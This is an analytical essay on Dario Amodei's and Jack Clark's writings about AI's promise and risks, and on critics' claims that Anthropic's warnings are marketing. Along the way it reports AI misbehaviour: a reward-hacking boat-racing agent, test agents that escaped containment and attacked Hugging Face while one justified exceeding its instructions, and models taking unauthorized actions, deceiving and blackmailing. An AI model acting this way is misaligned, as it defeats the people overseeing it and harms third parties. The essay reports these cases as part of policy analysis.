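Amodei opens his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* by denying that he is a pessimist or "doomer", a conclusion he says people sometimes draw because he talks so much about risks. He focuses on risks because he thinks they are all that stands between humanity and a very good future. He does not mention regulatory capture.

He gives four reasons for having said so little about the benefits before:

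- **Leverage.** Market forces will bring many of the benefits whatever he says, while people's actions can greatly change the size of the risks.
- **Propaganda.** A company that dwells on the good its product will do can look as if it is distracting people from the harm. He adds that too much "talking your book" is bad for the soul.
- **Grandiosity.** He dislikes hearing AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation.
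- **Science fiction.** Talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes the subject seem unreal and puts most people off.

He wrote the essay anyway because he thought people need hope as well as fear to motivate them. He wrote in a plain tone for general readers, though he admits in a footnote that he breaks his own rule by ending with a science fiction novel.

The point about leverage implies that a company can sound much gloomier than its leader feels, because he speaks mainly about what he thinks people can change. That is a reasonable explanation of Anthropic's emphasis on danger, but outsiders cannot easily check it, and a company that simply wanted to frighten lawmakers would sound much the same.

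Amodei assumes that "powerful AI" will arrive fairly soon (he thought it could come as early as 2026) and asks what would happen in the five to ten years afterwards. He defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

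He does not expect these geniuses to solve everything overnight. Cells grow at a fixed speed, some questions need data that nobody has, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. So for each field he asks how much more progress extra intelligence would bring.

He thinks AI could speed up biology a great deal. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He argues that a shortage of talent limits these discoveries, because the same few researchers often make several of them and many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. If AI made such discoveries ten times as frequent, biology would make 50 to 100 years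 of progress in five to ten years. He doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Amodei derives a list of forecasts from this, and says it will almost certainly prove wrong in the details:

- reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases
- a fall of 95% or more in both cancer cases and cancer deaths
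- prevention of Alzheimer's and of most genetic disease
- cures for most mental illness
- a human lifespan of about 150 years

The argument about talent is plausible, but part of his evidence has another explanation. A few researchers may make many of the discoveries because they have the best laboratories and the most money, which AI would not automatically multiply. Some forecasts also go beyond the trends he cites. He says that because cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, people are on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and by 87% in 100, so a 95% fall within a decade would require more than a century's progress at the current rate. He supports the forecast of a longer lifespan by noting that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. As he acknowledges, that gain came mostly from preventing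 early deaths, especially among children, and slowing old age is a different problem.

Amodei is less confident about poverty, because growth depends on people and institutions, some of them corrupt, that intelligence cannot easily change. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. His "dream scenario" is for developing economies to grow by 20% a year, compared with about 10% in the most successful East Asian economies. Half of that growth would come from better, AI-assisted economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person was about $2,000, up to China's current level in five to ten years. But at 20% a year, $2,000 becomes only about $5,000 after five years. It would take ten years to reach $12,400, which is close to China's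 level, and population growth would delay it further.

Most of Amodei's essay is about AI's promise, but he returns to its dangers when he discusses politics. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favor democracy or peace, because it also helps with propaganda and surveillance. He proposes an "entente", in which democracies would secure the AI supply chain, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries, and use their lead to gain military superiority. Countries that supported the coalition would receive a share of AI's benefits. His case for export controls was therefore already part of his essay on AI's benefits. On jobs, he expects that AI will eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economic system no longer makes sense, and he has no clear answer for what should replace it.

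He asks for little else. He hopes a group of experts will write a better version, and that companies and governments will make sure poor countries are not left out. He proposes no safety law, although Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the month before.

### Clark's creature

Jack Clark gave his talk at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, to people who mostly agreed with him that AI was advancing very fast. He told them that they belonged to an elite whose private conversation about AI was about to become public. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) begins with a childhood memory. Clark would see shapes in his dark bedroom and fear that they were creatures, then turn on the light and find a pile of clothes on a chair, a bookshelf or a lampshade.

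He says that with AI, people have turned on the light and found real creatures. Others, he says, desperately want to believe that these are only clothes on a chair, and some are spending huge sums to persuade the public that AI is just a tool. The clothes represent AI as an ordinary machine that its makers have mastered, while the creature represents AI as something they grew and don't fully understand. He is not claiming that AI is conscious. In a note added to the published version, he says his feelings and policy ideas don't depend on whether the systems are self-aware, because he finds behavior that nobody can fully explain or predict frightening either way. But a story about clothes that start to move in the dark can still suggest that AI is conscious.

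Clark points to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out the month before and showed more signs than earlier models of acting as though it knew what it was. He also describes an experiment from 2016, when he and Amodei were at OpenAI. Researchers there had trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score. Instead of finishing the race, the system steered the boat in circles, hitting the same high-score target repeatedly while crashing into walls and catching fire. The experiment shows that a system can pursue exactly what its training rewards and still do something its designers never wanted. Clark says there is no difference between the boat and a language model trained to be helpful. That overstates the similarity, because a game score is much cruder than the human judgments that shape a chatbot, though those judgments can also be a poor measure of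 helpfulness.

Clark's title pairs optimism with fear, but he uses "optimism" in an unusual sense. He defines a technology optimist as someone who thinks that developers can build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in general) and that it might arrive soon, and a pessimist as someone who thinks AGI is impossible. By this definition, Eliezer Yudkowsky is an optimist even though he expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, and someone who thinks AI will do a lot of good but never be more than a useful tool is a pessimist.

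Clark says that he came to this optimism reluctantly, after years of watching systems improve as developers gave them more computing power. He recalls calling Amodei early in the morning or late at night to say, "I am worried that you continue to be right". His fear depends on his confidence that the technology will work, because an AI that was never going to be very capable would not be frightening. He does not use that confidence to reassure anyone. He also says he is optimistic that people can make AI work for them, but adds that success is not certain. He says almost nothing about cures or growth, so Sacks was right that the talk dwells on fear.

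Clark's requests are modest compared with his imagery. He wants AI specialists to spend less time persuading people of their own theories of disaster and more time listening to labor groups, social groups and religious leaders. He mentions a schoolteacher in his wife's family who had a nightmare about being stuck in traffic behind a robot car. The only policy he proposes is transparency, which would have companies publish data about the things that worry people.

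### The essay on risks

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on January 26, 2026, the week after the World Economic Forum met in Davos. He presents it as a companion to his earlier essay on AI's benefits, covering the risks humanity must get through first. The title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilization how it survived its technological adolescence. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay to Fortune's readers more for its remedies than for its warnings.

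Amodei reuses his 2024 definition of powerful AI almost word for word, including the "country of geniuses" that he had used 15 months earlier to explain why AI might cure cancer. This time he asks what a national security adviser would think if 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027 and worked ten times as fast as everyone else. The adviser would have five worries: the country might be hostile, terrorists might use its people as mercenaries, a dictator or a company might use it to seize power, its success might cause mass unemployment, and the speed of change might destabilize everything else. For Amodei, the promise and the danger both come from a very large supply of intelligence, and they differ in who directs it and toward what.

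Amodei gives AI's promise little space in his opening pages. He says that the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, and that a "hugely better world" lies on the other side.

Amodei also sets three rules for talking about the risks: avoid "doomerism", admit uncertainty, and intervene "as surgically as possible". He uses "doomerism" for both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI. He had been called a doomer himself, and was now applying a version of the word to others. He blames sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 for a backlash that polarized the subject, and says that by 2025 AI's opportunities, more than its risks, were driving political decisions. His rule against language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" fits awkwardly with his own reference to a film about aliens, and even more so with Clark's fairy tale three months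 earlier.

thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* objects to this passage. Mowshowitz, who worries more than Amodei does, calls "quasi-religious" an ad hominem attack and says that some of Amodei's descriptions of more worried people are clearly strawmen. In his view, Amodei is trying to look like the sensible middle between two extremes when the evidence does not lie in the middle. That is a fair complaint about the word "quasi-religious", which is no more an argument than "doomer" is.

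But Amodei also rejects the main argument for doom, which is that an AI trained to pursue many different goals will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and so will seek power over people. He replies that this treats a vague idea about incentives as proof, and that it assumes a model single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models pick up many humanlike motives from the texts they train on.

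Amodei then offers a more moderate version that does worry him. Models already behave in strange ways that nobody intended, and as they become more capable, some of that behavior could be both persistent and destructive. A model might imitate stories about AI rebellions, for example, or decide that humanity deserves punishment for how it treats animals. Amodei rejects the claim that first principles show catastrophe to be certain, or even probable. He still thinks there is a real chance of it, so he differs from the people he calls doomers mostly over how likely it is and what should be done about it.

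Amodei was cautious about remedies in January. He wanted companies to act voluntarily and governments to pass limited rules while everyone learned whether there was evidence to justify stronger ones. He warned that rules can destroy economic value, coerce people who may turn out to be right, or backfire, but he allowed that much stronger action might one day be necessary. According to Puel's French commentary *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026), he also held in January that slowing AI down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed.

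Amodei's October statement had stressed agreement with the Trump administration, but in this essay he complained that some American policymakers denied that AI posed any risks. He said he wanted to "jolt people awake", which is hard to reconcile with his rule of sobriety. He was plainly not writing only for people who already agreed with him. Mowshowitz thought his intended reader was someone who knew the basics, had not thought much about AI and would listen because of who was speaking.

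### From warning to slowing down

By June, Amodei was asking for more than limited rules. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. On September 12 he went further and called for a slowdown, at the end of a week in which Anthropic employees had warned publicly that AI might lead to human extinction.

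*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) opens with AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, speed up economic growth, and bring a renaissance of democracy. He mentions his father's death and his own survival of an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In 2024 he counted the five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, but in September 2026 he counted them from the present. The two forecasts are consistent only if powerful AI is arriving about now, which is also his reason for alarm.

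He then spends a paragraph on the risks before describing Anthropic's strategy. He argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless, so the company has looked for a middle way. He says that it has kept warning the public and arguing for regulation even when people accused it of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". He doesn't rebut the accusations in that passage, and presents them as a consequence of speaking up.

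Two things changed his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, because developers were increasingly using it to build the next generation. The second was an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face. CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* says that the agents escaped their test environment, coordinated through an improvised message board and carried out about 17,600 operations inside Hugging Face's systems. The company had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. On the message board, one agent admitted that it had gone beyond its instructions, but reasoned that the task could not be done otherwise and that the others were doing the same.

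Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His forecast assumes that AI's capabilities keep rising at their recent pace while its behavior gets no better. The incident is good evidence that such behavior happens outside the simulated tests that labs used to cite, but much weaker evidence for his timeline. He also says that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic, which makes it harder to read the passage as an attack on a competitor.

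His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for others. CzechCrunch reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish their findings without the company editing them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. According to CzechCrunch, a model that could escape ordinary containment, for example, would need certification before its developer went further. Since an agreement among competitors could look like a cartel, Amodei wants the government to sponsor it and grant an exemption from antitrust law.
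3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

He also explains why he opposed a pause in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models are worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists what he would use the time for: running the work more carefully, making models behave as intended, understanding their inner workings, and testing them. This is a coherent reason for changing his mind, and it meets the condition he set in January, when he said stronger measures would need stronger evidence. It does not explain how slowing down went from impossible to feasible in eight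 months. Puel points out that the measures Anthropic took on its own were still modest.

The second part, which Amodei published on November 30, is mainly for lawmakers, since it outlines the five principles for legislation. He again starts with AI's promise and his early career as a biologist, but quickly moves to the idea that joins the promise to the dangers. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully people train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, what safeguards they add, and whether they are willing to hold it back. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to imagine building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. He accepts that people can never reduce the risks to zero, but thinks that with the right choices they "can make them very small". He adds that carefully built AI will be one of the best defenses against AI that others build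 carelessly.

He also gives his most concrete account of how the race to the top should work. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. He concludes that Anthropic must both steer in the right direction and slow down, though he still thinks stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

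### The argument in four steps

Across the five texts, Amodei and Clark put the weight in different places, but they are working from one argument, which Amodei gives in full:

1. AI will soon be very powerful, better than people at nearly all intellectual work.
2. Because it is so powerful, it could do enormous good and enormous harm.
3. The amount of harm depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it.
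4. Careful builders, together with rules that make the others careful, can therefore keep the dangers small and secure the benefits.

Some critics do not accept that AI will be so powerful. Amodei points to a decade in which models improved predictably as developers used more computing power, but he concedes that the trend may not continue. Others expect powerful AI but doubt that it will change the world as much as he thinks. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias with raising the concern that better-than-human intelligence may add little, because data and social factors limit progress. He answers that concern with his list of limiting factors.

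Andreessen and Huang are enthusiastic about what AI can do but reject the warnings of harm. In January 2026 Amodei responded to an argument much like Andreessen's about the toaster, with a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner in the toaster's place. He answered that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating, which no household appliance does. The incidents of that summer strengthened his answer, but they do not show how large the harm will become, which is what Huang and Sacks mostly dispute.

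Amodei weakened the argument about benefits when he wrote in 2024 that the basic development of AI, and many of its benefits, seemed inevitable. If that is true, one company could decline to build it and humanity would lose very little. His remaining reason for building is that somebody worse would do it instead, so the case for Anthropic depends more on what its competitors would do than on the cures AI might produce. Karpf, who studies technology executives' manifestos, disagrees that AI's development is inevitable. He argues that nothing about its future is, because technologies follow money and regulation changes where the money is.

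The most serious dispute is over Amodei's claim that the risks depend on our choices, which he needs in order to be neither a doomer nor a booster. Few critics deny that care makes some difference, but they doubt that it makes enough. The claim does not imply that any choice now available would make the risks very small, just as a surgeon's skill can matter a great deal in an operation that most patients do not survive. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* complains that Amodei asserts the claim more than he argues for it, and doesn't explain why he thinks people can build AI safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no account of how the company would find out. The promise is also weaker now that Anthropic has dropped its formal pledge to pause.

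In *Reacting to Darios “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes that he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, not one or two. America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he concludes that a domestic slowdown would not be enough and that an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If Lifland and Amodei are both right about China's position, the five principles would provide a useful delay but could not make the risks as small as Amodei says.

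People who want less regulation and people who want more both attack the last step. Sacks thinks rules of this kind would protect Anthropic and slow America down. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's example does as much harm as good, because a safety-focused lab at the frontier encourages others to race toward more powerful systems as well as toward better safety practices. He considers even the best practices "woefully inadequate". He also wants Amodei to answer the writer Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. Amodei has given three reasons for not pausing: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and people can build AI safely. A pause that China joined would remove only the first reason.

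## Are the warnings, or the promises, a sales pitch?

A company can believe what it says and also profit from saying it. Some critics think Anthropic's warnings are advertising, because a product dangerous enough to alarm governments sounds powerful and worth buying. Others think the company advertises itself through its promises of cures and its reputation for taking care. In a long post on X in August 2026, Amodei answered people who object to the warnings.

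### Baker's complaint and Amodei's reply

The argument began on Sacks's podcast, All-In. The investor Gavin Baker said there and on X that Amodei's warnings had helped fuel a backlash against AI in the United States, particularly against data centers (The Indian Express, 2026). He said Amodei had "lost the argument" over regulation and should try to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry".

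Baker also said that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point", according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), a reprint of a Fortune newsletter. Baker thought the remark showed a "maximalist" vision in which only Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use very powerful AI. Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's communications chief, called the story "complete and utter nonsense".

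Baker's complaint about the backlash does not fit easily with Sacks's theory that Anthropic spreads fear as a business strategy. Anthropic needs data centers as much as its competitors do, so if its warnings turn people against data centers, they cost it money. Both men can be right only if Anthropic expects to gain more from regulation than it loses from being unpopular, which would be hard to show.

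In his reply, posted on August 15, Amodei denied that his messaging had been too negative and said it was "about equally balanced between risks and benefits". His 2024 essay on AI's benefits casts some doubt on this, because in it he explained why he had said so little about them until then. Most of the long essays he has published since are about risks and the laws he wants, although the two from the autumn of 2026 open with the benefits. A count of all his interviews might be closer to equal. But Sacks's original complaint was about headlines, and a forecast of mass job losses gets more attention than a forecast of cures.

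Amodei also denied that he or any other AI leader was the main cause of the public's bad opinion of AI. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust", because ordinary people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and said a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not win them back. Opposition to data centers does have causes unrelated to him or to warnings about extinction. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, a column hostile to Anthropic, mentions complaints about water and energy use, and even a theory that data centers are part of a plot to achieve immortality. The warnings could still add to existing distrust, which is consistent with Amodei's claim that they are not the primary cause.

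Amodei then suggested a better criticism. AI companies, including Anthropic, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", he wrote, and that was "totally on us". He thought most people now found talk of curing cancer deceptive, and that only curing it would persuade them. Fidji Simo of OpenAI, who said she disagreed with Amodei on most things, called this "spot on". She added that people often forget how much work it takes to get from a smarter model to a cure.

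This concession was generous but also convenient, because the remedy for undelivered benefits is to keep building AI, which Anthropic wants to do anyway. It also shifted the discussion away from Baker's question, which was whether the warnings were doing harm.

Amodei said Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose regulations that would slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing to train and run. But he said this was very different from expecting only one or a few companies to exist.

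Sacks answered on August 17, pointing out that Amodei had not personally denied Baker's story and that doing so would have been easy if it were false. He said regulation often comes about because rich industry groups persuade the government to write the rules they want. He also said Amodei believed frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize".

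The missing denial proves little, because Anthropic had already denied the story and Baker had heard it secondhand. Sacks's last point is more serious, because it would matter even if Amodei's motives were perfect. The Fortune newsletter answered Sacks's general case against regulation by pointing to restaurants. Big chains find it easier to comply with food safety rules, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks all regulation ends in monopoly, but the comparison is weaker for frontier AI, where only a handful of companies compete even without much regulation.

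### The forecast about office jobs

Sacks and Huang both accuse Amodei of exaggerating, and his forecast about jobs is the easiest of his warnings to check. Axios interviewed him and published the forecast in May 2025, writing that AI could wipe out "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years.

Critics soon dropped the qualifications from Amodei's forecast. Freedom Bunker quotes Sacks describing it on All-In that month as "something like 50% of white collar jobs", and Huang's versions were larger still. If one office job in five is entry-level, Amodei's forecast covers a tenth of all office jobs, and Sacks's version, which leaves out "entry-level", is five times as large.

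The forecast was alarming even with its qualifications. American unemployment was a little over 4% at the time, in a labor force of about 170 million, so a rise to 10% would put roughly 10 million more people out of work. Apart from the pandemic, unemployment last reached 10% in 2009, after the financial crisis.

By late 2026 the evidence supported the direction of the forecast much better than its size. In an August 2026 update of their Stanford research, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Amodei was worried about this group. But the title of the update begins "No Widespread Displacement", and a 19% gap does not mean that AI has eliminated 19% of the jobs, because part of the gap can come from growth in other occupations or from hiring cuts in the technology industry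 that would have happened anyway.

Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so it has not failed. But job losses would have to accelerate sharply for it to come true, since the economists found a 19% gap nearly four years after ChatGPT came out. Sacks said in 2025 that there was "simply no evidence" for this level of alarm. There is now some evidence that AI is making it harder for young people to get office jobs, but still none that half of those jobs will disappear.

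The forecast could also help Anthropic sell its product. Public, a commentary site, argues that the company needs investors to believe AI will replace millions of workers, because only savings on that scale could justify a trillion-dollar valuation. Anthropic does tell investors that its market is enormous, and Karpf notes that it has put the potential revenue at $30 trillion. An employer who reads that AI can do half of the work of junior staff may well want to buy it. But voters and lawmakers read the same forecast, and some will want to tax or restrict the product. If Anthropic were thinking only of sales, it could have given the forecast to employers privately.

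### What Anthropic has given up

Costs are better evidence of sincerity than essays, because a company that only wanted to look worried would try not to pay them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. He gave examples in a public exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had questioned what kind of company Anthropic was. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces both men's lists. Amodei's includes:

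- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- delaying the release of Claude Mythos, its most capable model at the time
- filtering requests about biology very strictly
- clashing with the Defense Department
- contributing 5% in stock to a public benefit fund
- supporting SB 53 and export controls

The last of these is the least persuasive, since SB 53 cost Anthropic little and export controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

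An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* in September 2025 that the company's ban on sales to Chinese customers would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders cannot check this, but if it is right, the loss was a few percent of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $7 billion a year that October. The ban also had business advantages. Chinese customers could have used Claude's answers to train imitations of it, and Anthropic would have looked foolish asking Washington to deny chips to its own clients. A company with no concern about safety might have made the same choice despite the lost revenue.

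The biology filters are better evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings. A strict filter sometimes blocks legitimate scientists, who can take their work to a competitor, and it brings little publicity. Anthropic would benefit if the filter prevented a disaster that would have ruined the company, but that is a good reason to run the filter only if the company thinks such a disaster is possible.

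Anthropic has also lost time. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of its unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions. Any company would have strong legal and practical reasons to stop and investigate after such an incident, whatever it thought about extinction, and OpenAI had already paused some training after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. The pause therefore shows prudence but is weak evidence of motive.

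In November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is harder to explain as damage control. Anthropic was ahead of most companies, so waiting was less of a risk for it, but a company that cared only about winning would not have given up those weeks while Google kept releasing new models. The news came out 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to help sell them.

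Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions Amodei cites came at substantial cost to Anthropic. He thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the decision, sometimes in ways the public could not see. Amodei concedes that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each one.

Calvin lists opposing evidence. Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, formed a team to design its own chips, and spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. It has also dropped its promise to pause and proposed a bill to Congress that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei disputes some of the list. Most of the actions Calvin mentions bring Anthropic closer to very powerful AI, while most of those Amodei mentions make it more careful along the way. A company that sincerely believes its warnings and also badly wants to win would do both kinds of things.

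One item on Calvin's list bears on the claim that Anthropic uses fear as marketing. After Anthropic's models broke into outside organizations' systems, the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests, and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this explanation. Anthropic could have used the incidents to frighten lawmakers, but it played the danger down. Critics can still reasonably complain that Anthropic talks more readily about danger in general than about danger its own product has caused.

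### Mythos, the dropped promise and the stock market

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, is the best example of a precaution that was also good publicity. According to thezvi's *AI #163*, the model had found critical security flaws in every major operating system and browser. Instead of selling it to the public, Anthropic first gave access to cybersecurity companies, under a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could help repair the flaws. This was also strong advertising, because anyone who heard about it learned that Anthropic had a model too powerful to sell to the public.

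It is easy to exaggerate what the publicity was worth, though. Mowshowitz reported in the same issue that Anthropic's annual revenue had more than doubled to $19 billion in January and February alone, and had since reached $30 billion. Mythos cannot have caused that growth, which came before it. The companies in the program could also check whether the flaws were real, and Anthropic would not have invited them to look if it were bluffing.

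Anthropic has not always been so open to outside checks. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* mentions a *Financial Times* report that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A government spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic.

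The dropped promise to pause is stronger evidence for the critics. Since 2023, Anthropic's scaling policy had required it to hold back models that lacked the required protections, even if its competitors carried on. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Kaplan, its chief scientist, said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic will consider a delay if it is ahead and thinks continuing would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. It also promises regular risk reports and safety efforts at least equal to its competitors'.

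Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said Anthropic was giving up the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She also thinks Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm chatbots cause now, including the use of Claude to commit fraud and steal Mexican government data.

Kaplan's argument makes sense if the danger is real and the competitors are less careful. But Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise, and it won trust and probably employees by making it. The change shows that the company will give up a safeguard when keeping it puts it at a disadvantage, so people should put less weight on its other voluntary promises. It doesn't show that Anthropic has stopped believing in the danger, or that it never did.

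Some critics think the warnings are for investors. When Amodei published his essay on risks in January 2026, Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* pointed out that Anthropic was trying to raise billions of dollars at a valuation of $350 billion, which gave him a financial interest in presenting himself as the solution. In June, after Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) observed that both companies were sharpening their warnings as they prepared to go public.

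The timing of a warning is, on its own, very weak evidence that it is a sales pitch. Anthropic has been raising money for most of its existence, so almost any warning it gives will come near a funding round. Amodei was also working on AI's risks in 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic.

The stock-market listing is more informative because of what Anthropic told investors. It sold shares on November 19 in the largest listing ever, raising about $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in its filing, in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and said Claude had accounted for more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September. Amodei calls this process recursive self-improvement in his essays, and its complete form is the danger that worries him most.

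Anthropic has used the same fact as a warning and as a selling point. This is good evidence that a warning can help the business, but not that the warning is false, because a process can be profitable for a company and dangerous for everyone. Amodei also didn't hide the conflict from investors. He called for a slowdown two months before the listing, and afterwards proposed a law that would make companies wait before using a new model to improve its successors, which would limit the advantage described in the filing.

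### What the employees have said

Anthropic's employees would presumably know if the fear were only marketing. On September 9, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI could cause human extinction. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Fortune (2026), he said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no competitor would be as responsible. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), then confirmed that the company believed in the danger. He estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.

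Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation. It would be strange for Anthropic to do this while preparing for a stock-market listing, because a former employee called the company irresponsible in a post that drew more than 170 million views.

In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz says that the labs, and Anthropic especially, discourage current employees from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. He argues that companies trying to profit from fear would encourage such talk, and worried employees would not have to resign before speaking. This is a good argument against the claim that the labs are running a deliberate campaign of fear, but it doesn't rule out that the chief executive wants to choose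 which fears the public hears about, and when.

Reporters who know Anthropic mostly think its leaders are sincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on his years of "weighing corporate BS" to conclude that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agrees that the staff are worried but thinks this makes the company worse. Shapira argues that if the people most afraid of AI build it anyway, they make it acceptable for anybody to build it.

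Sacks used a similar argument after Amodei's September essay. He told CBS News that it made no sense to run a frontier AI company if you thought the technology would end humanity, and that Amodei should explain how to make it safe or "step aside", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. This differs from his 2025 accusation because it depends on Amodei meaning what he says. Sacks added that AI companies that can't control the technology shouldn't build it. Taken literally, this would stop them all if Amodei is right about the risks, but in the same interview Sacks opposed a pause, saying China would race ahead.

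### "Anthropic is not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, whose one-sentence warning about extinction Amodei had signed in 2023, published the "MisAnthropic Statement". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes the statement. Its signatories contend that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of undercutting its own safety pledges and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

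At least 80 well-known people signed at first. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, in *AISN #86*. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said that Anthropic's leaders warn in public of uncontrollable systems but privately boast to investors that self-improvement is their "competitive advantage".

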